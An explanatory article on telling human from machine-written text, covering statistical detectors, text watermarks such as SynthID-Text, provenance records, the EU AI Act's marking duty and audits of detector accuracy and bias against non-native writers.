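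The result applies to very long texts. It assumes that only a fixed number of recent tokens affect the next one and that every possible context keeps recurring, so that even a rare context can eventually reveal that a machine wrote the text. A two-page essay is too short for every possible context to recur.

Li and colleagues also propose clipping the scores, so that no single token can count too heavily in favour of a human. The log ratio is 0.5 for "hill" and −3.1 for "sink", so one "sink" that an editor slips in cancels the evidence of six "hills". With a floor of −1, it cancels only two. However, clipping also discards some real evidence of human authorship. When the researchers replaced 20% of machine-written passages with human text, clipping improved the average detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate for all seven detectors they tried. For Binoculars, the gain was 27 percentage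 points when the replacements were scattered at random. On a broader benchmark, the gains were smaller and varied with the kind of edit.

The two-source picture also works less well for mixed texts. OpAI-Bench (2026) consists of human documents that AI revised step by step, with nine versions of each. Detectors were often less accurate on the intermediate versions than on either the human originals or the heavily revised ones.

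### How detectors approximate the ratio

A working detector has neither distribution, and designers have found two main ways around this.

One way to detect machine text is to calculate a score from the probabilities of an available model. Raw probability works poorly, because a plain text on a familiar subject is probable whoever wrote it. A detector must compare it with a stand-in for the probability that a human would write the text, and Koike and colleagues show that many well-known methods differ mainly in which stand-in they use. DetectGPT uses the average over many slightly reworded versions of the text, and checks whether the original is more probable than that, as machine text tends to be. Binoculars divides the text's surprise under one model by the surprise expected from a second model's predictions in the same contexts. An odd subject raises both numbers, so it changes the ratio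 less.

Fast-DetectGPT avoids the rewording by comparing each token with the model's other options at that point:

$$\frac{\sum_t \left(\log q(x_t) - \mathbb{E}[\log q(\tilde{x}_t)]\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}[\log q(\tilde{x}_t)]}}$$

Here $q(x_t)$ is the probability of the actual token given the text before it, and $\tilde{x}_t$ is a random draw from the model at the same position. The numerator measures how much more probable the actual tokens are than the model's average choice, and the denominator puts the result on a common scale. Under the machine's probabilities for the four endings, "hill" scores 0.6 and "sink" scores −6.3. Apart from its sign and scale, this score is the difference between log-perplexity and entropy that Radvand and colleagues use.

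A score based only on a text's probability under the machine can miss obvious differences. *AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary "Kingdom of Bit" whose language has only two tokens, 1 and 0. If a machine writes each half the time, all texts of a given length are equally probable under the machine and get the same score. Suppose the people of the kingdom only ever write 1. After 20 ones in a row, the likelihood ratio would favour a human author by about a million to one, but the score would be the same as for any other 20-token text. Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to learn from examples how much weight to give each level of probability. This works whenever the machine's two probabilities differ, but not when they are equal.

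The other way is to train a classifier on many texts of known origin. If half of the examples are machine-written, the ideal classifier gives text *x* the score

$$c(x) = \frac{P_M(x)}{P_M(x) + P_H(x)}$$

The likelihood ratio is then $c/(1-c)$, so a score of 0.98 corresponds to a ratio of 49. The classifier can learn this ratio without anyone calculating either probability. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) tests the idea on a problem where the exact ratio is known. It weights the samples from one source by the estimated ratio. If the estimate is right, the weighted samples are indistinguishable from those of the other source. A well-trained classifier with well-calibrated scores performed almost identically to the exact ratio on this check, which also revealed errors in poorer approximations. For text, the ratio that a classifier learns applies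 only to the kinds of human and machine writing in its training examples.

A designer can control a detector's false-positive rate even if its scores are poor estimates of the likelihood ratio. The designer runs the detector on, say, 1,000 new human texts and sets the threshold so that only ten score higher, which gives a false-positive rate of about 1% for similar texts. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) applies a likelihood-ratio test to a language model's internal vectors instead of to the words, then sets its threshold in this way on a separate human sample. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, train a classifier for cases when nobody knows which model to suspect, and let the user choose the false-positive rate. Their human texts come from eight fields, including medicine, law and news, and all date from before ChatGPT's release in November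 2022, to keep out machine writing. The chosen rate may not hold for a writer whose prose is unlike any of these texts.

### Estimating the share in a large collection

Evidence that is too weak to identify any one document can still show how much of a large collection is machine-written. Suppose that 45.2% of 10,000 sentences end with "hill", and that people write this ending 40% of the time and the machine 66.2%. The observed rate is 5.2 percentage points above the human rate, and it would be 26.2 points above if the machine had written every sentence, so the machine wrote about 20% of them. Chance could move this estimate by about four points either way. But a sentence that ends with "hill" has only a 29% probability of being the machine's, which is too low to fairly accuse its author.

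Weixin Liang and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2024. As *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) explains, it treats the collection as a mixture and looks for the machine share $\alpha$ that makes the observed sentences most probable:

$$\max_\alpha \sum_i \log\left[(1-\alpha)\,P_H(x_i) + \alpha\,P_M(x_i)\right]$$

The two distributions are word frequencies. For computer science papers, the human frequencies come from abstracts published before November 2023, and the machine frequencies come from a language model's paraphrases of the same abstracts. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* uses the method to look for machine-written text in scientific papers and their peer reviews.

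Other researchers have estimated AI use across whole collections of text. Zhou and colleagues' 2026 paper cites findings that AI assisted with at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and that language models processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a medical database.

A large collection reduces random error in the estimate, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the word frequencies. If scientists start to use a chatbot's favourite words in their own writing, the estimated share will rise even if they write every sentence themselves. Because the mixture method counts sentences, an estimate of 10% could mean that a machine wrote one paper in ten or a tenth of every paper.

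## The view that authorship must be shown by marks or records

If the words of a text are weak evidence of who wrote it, an examiner can look for other evidence. A company can make its model leave a hidden pattern, called a watermark, in everything the model writes. Writers can keep their drafts, work under supervision or answer questions about what they wrote. As Schnell puts it, "Sometimes a weak experiment needs a better experiment, not a more confident classifier." The formula for the lowest possible error still applies, but to a different pair of distributions, because a watermark moves the machine's distribution away from the human one and a record gives the examiner evidence besides the text.

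### How a watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a watermark that changes only how the program picks each token:

1. The program combines the previous token with a secret key and puts them through a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token and key.
2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, for example of equal size.
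3. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, then applies the softmax as usual.
4. It draws the next token, and makes a new split for the one after that.

In the example of the four endings, the previous token is "a". Suppose the key puts "bay" and "sink" on the green list, and the bonus is 2. The probability of "bay" then rises from 0.24 to 0.70, "hill" falls from 0.66 to 0.26, and "sink" is still unlikely at 0.013. With a different previous token or a different key, "hill" might be green instead.

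To test a text, someone with the key works out the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are on it. They don't need the model or the prompt. If half of the vocabulary is green, a text written without the key should have about half its tokens on the green lists. The test measures how far the count is above that:

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

Here *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the total number of tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. Suppose 140 of 200 tokens are green, when chance would give about 100. Then *z* is 40 divided by 7.07, or about 5.7. About one in $10^8$ texts written without the key would score this high.

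Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried the method on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with a bonus of 2. The model's 200-token texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average. A threshold of *z* = 4, or about 128 green tokens, caught 98.4% of them, with an expected false-positive rate of 0.003%.

### Why the tester need not know how people write

A person could have written any watermarked text, even one with 140 green tokens, so a watermark can't give the certainty that the strictest critics of detection ask for. But the figure of one in $10^8$ doesn't depend on how people write. Other detectors need at least a rough idea of how probable a text is for a human writer. With a watermark, the tester takes the text as fixed and calculates how often a randomly chosen key would make so many of its tokens green. The randomness is in the key, so it makes no difference whether the writer is a novelist, a schoolchild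 or someone working in a second language.

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) makes this a formal requirement called soundness. For every text, the probability that the detector flags it under a randomly chosen key must be negligible. The requirement covers each text separately, so it also protects the students in Garland's argument whose style is close to the machine's. Even if a student wrote exactly as the unmarked model does, only about half the tokens in their essays would be green. The total variation distance between the student and the model might be zero without the key, but it can be close to one for a tester who has the key.

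The guarantee covers only texts written independently of the key. Someone who retypes a chatbot's answer, or quotes a long passage from it, copies the watermark along with the words. Repetition can also distort the count. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time, so an article that repeats the name often could get a high score by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once, or using more than one preceding token to make the split.

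A company may also use the same key for a long time. If a writer's favourite phrases happen to be green under that key, their next essay will probably have a high count too, so a second positive result is not fully independent of the first. The figure of one in $10^8$ is roughly the chance that a human text of 200 tokens has at least 140 green ones, not the probability that a person wrote a text with that count. If a company tested a billion human texts of this length, about eight would reach 140 by chance.

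### Watermarks that readers cannot notice

A bonus for green tokens changes how often the model uses each word in a given context, which can make the text worse. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson designed a scheme at OpenAI in 2022 that avoids this. Programs already use random numbers to pick tokens, and his scheme replaces some of those numbers with ones computed from a key. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson explains that this needn't lower quality because there are usually a huge number of about equally good answers, and the key only affects which of them the model gives.

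Google's SynthID-Text works on the same principle. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a knockout tournament between tokens. In the simplest version, the program draws two candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities. It uses the key and the last four tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1. It then picks the candidate with the higher value, or chooses at random if they tie.

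Suppose "bay" and "roof" have the value 1 and the other two endings have 0. "Hill" can then win only if neither candidate is "bay" or "roof", so its probability falls from 0.66 to 0.44. If the values are swapped, its probability rises to 0.88. The average of the two is 0.66, the same as without the watermark. But the winner has the value 1 in about 72% of cases, compared with 50% for text written without the key, and the tester looks for this excess. A full tournament has several rounds with new values in each, and Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds.

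Google tested the watermark on live users of its Gemini chatbot by comparing feedback on about 20 million responses, some watermarked and some not. The share of feedback that was a thumbs-up differed by 0.01 percentage points, and the share that was a thumbs-down by 0.02. Both differences could easily be due to chance. In a separate test on 3,000 questions, raters who saw watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side had no significant preference. Google then put the watermark into Gemini. Dathathri and colleagues believe this was the first large-scale use of a watermark in generated text.

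This version keeps the probabilities of any single response unchanged on average, but it makes different responses to the same question more alike, because the same four tokens always lead to the same values. Someone who collected many answers to one question might notice. Christ and colleagues set a stricter standard that rules this out. Under it, no feasible computation can tell the marked model from the original, even if the user freely chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Such a watermark can't noticeably lower the quality of the text, because a noticeable drop would reveal the watermark.

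To meet this standard, their program starts each response with ordinary random choices and tracks how improbable the response has become. They measure this in bits, as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability, so a passage with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. Once the response has enough bits, the program combines the text so far with the key to produce the numbers that pick the later tokens. An opening that improbable almost never occurs twice, so the program almost never reuses the same numbers.

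Like most modern cryptography, the proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, notes that no watermark can be undetectable to an observer with unlimited computing power. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) points out that, by this strict standard, the schemes of Kirchenbauer and colleagues and of Aaronson are both detectable without the key.

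### Why predictable text carries little signal

A watermark works by influencing a model's choice of words, so it needs text that could plausibly continue in more than one way. After "The quick brown fox", people and models will both write "jumps over the lazy dog". Those words provide no evidence of who wrote them unless the watermark changes them, which would spoil the sentence. The bonus for green tokens mostly leaves such predictable words unchanged. For example, if "Obama" has a probability of 0.999 after "Barack" and is on the red list, a bonus of 2 for every other token lowers its probability only to 0.993.

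More predictable text has a smaller excess of green tokens, so the tester needs more of it. If 70% of tokens are green, *z* reaches 4 after 100 tokens. At 60% it takes 400 tokens, and at 55% it takes 1,600.

In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment, most of the texts the watermark test missed were predictable, and these were typically human writing that the model had memorised. A model that recites *Harry Potter* would therefore leave almost no watermark.

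Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) lists other kinds of text with few free choices. Only one word can correctly complete the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, and when a model proofreads an essay, it chooses only a handful of the words. Anthropic adds that computer code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, because much of it has to be exact. Aaronson is more optimistic about code, because a programmer can name variables freely and write either a+b or b+a. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, which may leave less room for a watermark.

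### What a watermark leaves open

Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light changes but not a complete rewrite, and that OpenAI's tests also show that editing can weaken its watermark. Christ and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a determined user can always remove an undetectable watermark. Someone who learned enough about the pattern could also forge a watermark by putting the pattern into text that the model never wrote. The guarantee for human writers doesn't cover forgery, because a forged text is not independent of the key.

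A negative watermark test is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The writer may have edited the text heavily, or used a model that has no watermark. Each company's watermark needs its own key, so a full check would mean asking every company. Even that would miss text from many open models, because people who run a model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

A positive watermark test shows that the model chose many of the words, but not whose ideas they express. If a person writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every word of the English version, so the watermark runs throughout the translation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to tidy up or translate their own press releases could produce marked documents. This is less likely with light corrections,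 since Anthropic thinks they may leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected. Anthropic says the watermark doesn't identify the user and can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

If a company keeps the key to its mark secret, an accused writer has to trust the company's test. Publishing the key lets anyone run the test, but also lets them check whether their edits have removed the mark, or forge one.

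### Records of how a text came about

A company could instead keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the copies for a disputed text. A long exact match would be strong evidence that the model had produced those words before, even if they were too predictable to carry a watermark. But a user can paste in their own essay and ask the model to repeat it or correct the spelling, so the company would also have to store the prompts to show where the words came from. Dathathri and colleagues object that such a log would grow without end and that storing every conversation raises privacy concerns.

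One reader of Aaronson's post suggested storing only hashes of short passages, which would let a company confirm a match without keeping the text. Another asked what would stop the company from adding the hash of any text it liked. Relying on a log means trusting the company that keeps it, and the log covers only that company's models.

Signed content credentials deal with part of this problem. A content credential is a note, attached to a file, that records details such as which program made the file. The program's maker signs the note with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. The main standard is called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Anthropic attaches C2PA credentials to images that Claude produces, and many cameras and photo editors use the same standard.

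A valid signature shows who made the statement, but as Schnell points out, it doesn't show that the statement is true or complete. A word processor might correctly certify that someone typed an essay into it over three evenings, even if they were copying from a chatbot on their phone. Credentials are also easy to lose. OpenAI notes that uploading a file, changing its format or taking a screenshot can remove them. Text loses them especially easily, because copying the words into another document leaves the credential behind, whereas a watermark stays with the words even when someone retypes them.

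Draft histories are more informative when they show the writer changing their mind. A file in which finished paragraphs appear in order, with no corrections, fits copying better than composing. False starts, abandoned scenes and notes from months earlier are much harder to explain as copying, though a patient person could fake them. The Commonwealth Foundation relied on such evidence, along with interviews, when it cleared Nazir and the other winners. But many honest writers keep no drafts, or write in a program that doesn't save them, so a missing history is weak evidence against a writer.

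When writing is supervised, nobody has to work out afterwards who wrote it. If an invigilator watches a student write an essay by hand in a room without devices, the invigilator knows who put the words on the page, though the student may have memorised some of them beforehand. The method works only for texts short enough to write in one sitting. It can't show who wrote last month's coursework, and a student may write worse in an exam than at home for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

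### Questioning the writer

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words, if you question them, only repeat the same thing. Schnell argues that an AI detector faces the same difficulty, because its evidence is fixed before the examination begins. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, by contrast, the interrogator had to tell a machine from a person through written messages, but could choose each question in light of the previous answers.

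Schnell expresses the advantage with the formula for the lowest error at even odds. Let $\pi$ be a questioning strategy, which is a rule for choosing the next question from the conversation so far. Each strategy gives the human and the machine their own distributions over whole conversations, and the interrogator can choose the strategy that makes these distributions as different as possible:

$$\text{lowest error} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \sup_\pi \mathrm{TV}(P_H^\pi, P_M^\pi)\right]$$

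The symbol "sup" means the largest distance that the available strategies can reach or approach. A fixed list of questions is one of these strategies, so the freedom to adapt can't make the best interview less informative. Adapting can help a great deal, because the interrogator can follow up a vague answer and drop a line of questioning that reveals little.

The formula doesn't carry over directly to a classroom, because the student answers the teacher's questions even when a chatbot wrote the essay, whereas in Turing's game the machine answers for itself. The two sources are then students who wrote their essays and students who didn't. Suppose that 90% of the first group can explain why they chose a particular example, compared with 30% of the second. The distance between the groups on that question is 0.6, and a teacher relying on it alone would be wrong 20% of the time if the two groups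 were equally likely. If the students who used a chatbot spend an evening studying their essays, so that 70% of them can answer, the distance drops to 0.2 and the error rises to 40%. A teacher can respond with harder questions, such as changing an assumption and asking how the argument would have to change.

Schnell acknowledges that an honest student may do badly in an interview because of time pressure, a lack of fluency or an unfamiliar format. An interview is better evidence of whether a student understands an essay than of whether they wrote it. Understanding may matter most to a teacher, but it matters less to the judges of a short-story prize, because someone can talk intelligently about a story they didn't write.

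### Adoption and the duty to mark

For several years, companies had the technology to watermark text but little reason to use it. Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's leaders decided against his scheme mainly because they feared losing customers to a competitor without a watermark. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) reports that OpenAI publicly gave different reasons, citing worries about tampering and about stigmatising non-native English speakers. In November 2025, the institute found a text watermark at Google but none at OpenAI or Anthropic. California considered a general watermarking requirement but, according to Aaronson, applied it only to audio and visual content.

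Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. According to the European Commission, the method must be effective and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Text in circulation before August needs no mark, though another law firm, COBALT, notes that the Commission recommends adding one where feasible.

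A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signatories agree to watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens and can choose to log their models' output as well, according to the law firm Freshfields. They also agree to use signed and time-stamped metadata. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that fits this description. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission's list of signatories does not include the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Providers that don't sign have the same legal duty, but they have to show that their own methods are adequate.

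The Act also requires organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This requirement covers some news articles, but not an ordinary student essay.

Anthropic announced its watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, in August 2026 and is applying it worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models that support it, including some released long before the deadline, though several older ones may not mark text reliably under unusual settings. OpenAI followed in October with a system called textGrain. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, it marks text from ChatGPT and the coding assistant Codex for eligible users in the EU, and businesses that build on OpenAI's models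 can opt in anywhere. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarks an early technology "with significant limitations".

Few people can run the tests. OpenAI is giving access to researchers first. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, which have to apply. Google's detector was open only to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers when the Future of Life Institute looked at it in 2025.

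Anthropic and OpenAI announced watermarks for their chatbots' text after Nazir had won the prize, too late to help settle the dispute over "The Serpent in the Grove". A negative result from Google's detector would have been evidence that the story was not unedited or lightly edited Gemini text, but it could not have ruled out ChatGPT or Claude.

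## How far human and machine writing overlap

Without a watermark or a draft history, an examiner has only the text, and how well it can identify the writer depends on how much human and machine writing differ. Nobody can calculate this difference, because nobody knows how likely people are to write any given text. Researchers study it indirectly, by comparing how often people and models use particular words and constructions, or by testing how well detectors tell the two apart.

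### Whether models are becoming more like people

Training on human text makes a model write more like people, but instruction tuning, the later training that turns a "base model" into a helpful chatbot, seems to make it write less like them. The prediction that detection will fail depends on the assumption that better models write more like people.

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* in late 2023 and early 2025. They also had models write opening paragraphs from the headlines and the first three words. The older models were base versions of LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral, and the newer ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were instruction-tuned. The researchers then used a computer grammar of English to label the constructions in each sentence. One of their measures of variety, the Simpson index, is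 the probability that two constructions picked at random are of different kinds. If a writer uses three kinds 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the index is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 0.62.

The newspaper's prose hardly changed between the two periods, and its grammar was more varied than any model's. The newer models were less varied than the older ones, and so further from human writing by this measure, partly because they avoided specifics such as names, dates and measurements. The prompts may explain part of the change, since the newer models were told to write as a professional journalist, while the older ones simply continued the text. The models also ran with top-k and top-p truncation, which reduces variety by removing rare choices.

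Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measured texts on six dimensions of style and found that base models came closer to human variation than instruction-tuned ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest. Instruction tuning had little effect on the style of GPT-3.5's informational writing but made its fiction more extreme. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models on five kinds of writing. None used linguistic features as often as humans do, even after seeing up to three human examples.

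These results concern off-the-shelf models. A user who wants human-sounding text can train a model on examples of it. *When Detection Fails* (2025) did this with social media posts. Before the extra training, the models wrote posts that were too long, had too many hashtags and never mentioned other users. Afterwards, their posts differed less from people's on almost every feature. So the gap between human and machine writing depends on who uses the model and how hard they try, as well as on how advanced the model is.

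### Whether people are becoming more like models

Human language could also become more like the output of language models. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. The study attributed the rise to ChatGPT after comparing it with an estimate of how common the words would have been without it.

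A podcast host may be reading a script that a chatbot wrote, so unscripted speech is a better test of whether people are learning words from chatbots. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that chatbot words had also become more common in unscripted speech, but less sharply than in writing, and that the rise in "delve" was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that the spike in writing probably comes mostly from people using chatbots to write. To show that people are learning the words, researchers would have to follow the same speakers over time and record how much chatbot text they read, how they use AI and how their vocabulary changes.

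The same problem affects studies of writing. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) found that online students used words like "delve" more after ChatGPT appeared, but could not determine whether those words had also become more common in essays that students wrote unaided. According to estimates in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, language models had modified 22% of the content in computer science papers and 9% in mathematics papers up to September 2024. A change in the average paper could come entirely from the modified content.

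The change may also be fairly narrow. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracked 14,484 dictionary forms and found that slightly over a thousand had shifted. "Underscore" rose, for example, and "good" fell. The shifted forms are about 7% of those tracked and include some very common words. The paper calls this negligible compared with the tens of millions of distinct words in its data, but most words in a collection that large are very rare.

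Even a narrow change matters to a detector that relies on those words. Suppose a word appears in 10% of machine texts and 1% of human ones, so that seeing it multiplies the odds of machine authorship by ten. If people start using the word in 5% of their texts, seeing it only doubles the odds. A detector trained on older human writing will still multiply them by ten.

### Early evidence of bias

The best-known test of detectors on human writing dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from a Chinese educational forum. The essays were written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. For comparison, they used 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

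The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays, according to the published figures that Schnell quotes. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays, and 89 essays were flagged by at least one detector. For the American essays, the average was about 5%.

Liang and colleagues traced the difference to perplexity. People writing in a second language may use a smaller vocabulary and more familiar constructions, which makes their words easier for a model to predict. Many early detectors treated predictable text as machine-written. To test this, they asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's. The average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%, even though ChatGPT had now helped write the essays. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the rate for those essays rose to about 57%.

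These edits are the most convincing part of the study because they changed the wording while keeping the essays otherwise much the same. The comparison between the two groups is weaker because the groups also differed in age, task and country. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already old, and Liang and colleagues describe their samples as small.

A second study, published in 2024, found no evidence of a disadvantage for non-native writers. Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which ETS runs and many American graduate schools use in admissions. The detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's with nearly 100% accuracy. Schnell argues that the two studies need not conflict. Liang and colleagues tested general-purpose detectors on essays from elsewhere, while the ETS team trained its detectors on the same kind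 of essay it tested them on.

### Audits of newer detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open one based on the RoBERTa model. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had each of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a matching set. The table gives the range of error rates for two of the detectors across genres and models.

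| Passages | Pangram: human text flagged | Pangram: machine text missed | GPTZero: human text flagged | GPTZero: machine text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels and résumés (about 800–1,000 words) | 0% | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0–3% |
| News and blogs (about 200–450 words) | 0–0.1% | 0–1% | 0.5–1% | 0–5% |
| Reviews (about 80–130 words) | 0.5–0.8% | 0–2% | 1–2% | 0.5–7% |
| Under 50 words | 0–2.5% | 0–22% | 0–3% | 0–44% |

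The two highest figures, 22% and 44%, come from very short news items, and there seem to have been only about nine of these per model. Otherwise, the pattern fits the theory that longer texts hold more evidence.

The table shows the detectors at their best, because Jabarian and Imas chose a separate threshold for each genre using the same passages that they then scored. With these thresholds, Originality.ai missed at most 4% of Claude Opus 4's texts in any genre, but with a threshold of 0.5 for every genre, it missed 37% of them. Pangram did much better at 0.5, missing between 1.3% and 2.7% of each model's texts and flagging no human texts.

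The task may also have been easier than most real ones. Half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, and the models' writing didn't sound much like that of ordinary people. A standard readability formula put the human Amazon reviews at a seventh-grade level and GPT-4.1's versions at a college level.

Some people can do as well as the best software. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five frequent users to judge whether a person or a model had written each of 300 articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model had written the other half under the same headlines. The majority verdict was wrong on only one article. Four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing were quite confident but did little better than guessing. They flagged 57% of the model's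 articles as machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones.

The experts noticed words that models use often, such as "testament" and "crucial", and patterns that are harder to count. For example, human journalists keep repeating "says", while models use alternatives such as "notes" and "explains".

A single expert is much less reliable than five. One caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of those that o1-pro had rewritten to sound human. Another mistook 30% of the human articles in one batch for machine writing. A lone critic who recognises a chatbot's style in a story could be as accurate as the panel or as inaccurate as its worst member, and neither the critic nor the reader can tell which without a test.

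### Current models and imitated style

Epoch AI, a research institute, ran a more demanding test with the detectors available in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by an author and wrote a new one in the same style. Each model then wrote another passage on the same topic from a short prompt that didn't mention style.

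| Detector | Human text flagged | Short prompt: missed | Imitated style: missed | Imitated scientific writing: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 3.8% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

When the models wrote in their default style, they were no harder to detect than the models of 2025. Imitation made them harder to detect, particularly in scientific papers, where convention leaves authors less room for a personal style. Fiction was the easiest genre to detect, and Pangram missed only one of 99 stories written in imitation. This somewhat supports its verdict on "The Serpent in the Grove", although Epoch AI didn't test chatbot drafts that a writer had edited by hand, which pose a different problem.

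### Less favourable results

In *Evaluating the accuracy and reliability of AI content detectors in academic contexts*, Hadra, Cambridge and Mesbah (2026) tested Turnitin, which many universities use, and Originality on 192 texts, including essays by students of English as a foreign language. The detectors had to classify each text as human, machine or hybrid. Turnitin was right 61% of the time and Originality 69%.

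The hybrid texts account for much of this. Originality recognised only 2% of them but averaged 60% across the three categories, so it must have averaged about 89% across the purely human and purely machine-written categories. The same calculation gives only 61% for Turnitin, so it did poorly even without the hybrids.

Hadra and colleagues also found that both detectors did worse on longer texts. The best possible detector can't get worse with more text, so the decline must come from a weakness in the products or from which texts happened to be long. Originality's results favoured professional writers over the students, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

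False-positive rates vary so widely between detectors that an average is a poor guide to any one of them. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review of research relevant to medical students, reports a median false-positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers in six experiments, compared with 3.2% for native speakers. But when *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on one set of academic texts that non-native writers produced between 2018 and 2022, the rates ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%. The detectors that relied on how predictable each token was did worst.

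Thresholds can have just as large an effect. In *Who Writes What* (2025), an early detector called GLTR flagged every human text at a threshold of 0.25 and only 0.05% of them at 0.95. A false-positive rate therefore means little without the threshold and detection rate, since a detector that never flags anything has no false positives.

Even good detectors often flag human texts that AI has only lightly edited. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), a small model made extremely minor changes to human texts, and Pangram then flagged 43% of them and GPTZero 65%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found rates of 64% to 80% for Pangram and 38% to 49% for GPTZero on lightly edited scientific abstracts. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on whether the editing counts as writing.

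The same paper reports that the detectors flagged 9% to 15% of unedited abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Some of the scientists may have used a chatbot, so these flags are not confirmed errors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled applicants' essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". The false-positive rates were much higher if a label of "mixed" also counted as an accusation.

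Results differ for "humanizers", programs that rewrite machine text to evade detection. When Jabarian and Imas rewrote passages with StealthGPT, the detector Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, more than 96% of the rewritten abstracts escaped detection. The two studies used different texts and rewriting methods, so both results may be right, but a detector's good score against one humanizer is weak evidence that it will catch text from another.

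### What the companies report

Companies that sell detectors publish lower error rates than most outside researchers find. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a false-positive rate of 0.004% on academic essays and quotes Turnitin's own figure of 0.51%. Turnitin compared its results for native and non-native writers, using up to 2,000 texts for each combination of language group and length, and reported no statistically significant bias against English learners.

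The independent audits neither confirm nor refute a false-alarm rate as low as Pangram's. When a detector flags none of 495 human passages, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, even if the passages are independent. To support a rate of 0.004% at the same confidence, an auditor would need to test about 75,000 human essays with no false alarms.

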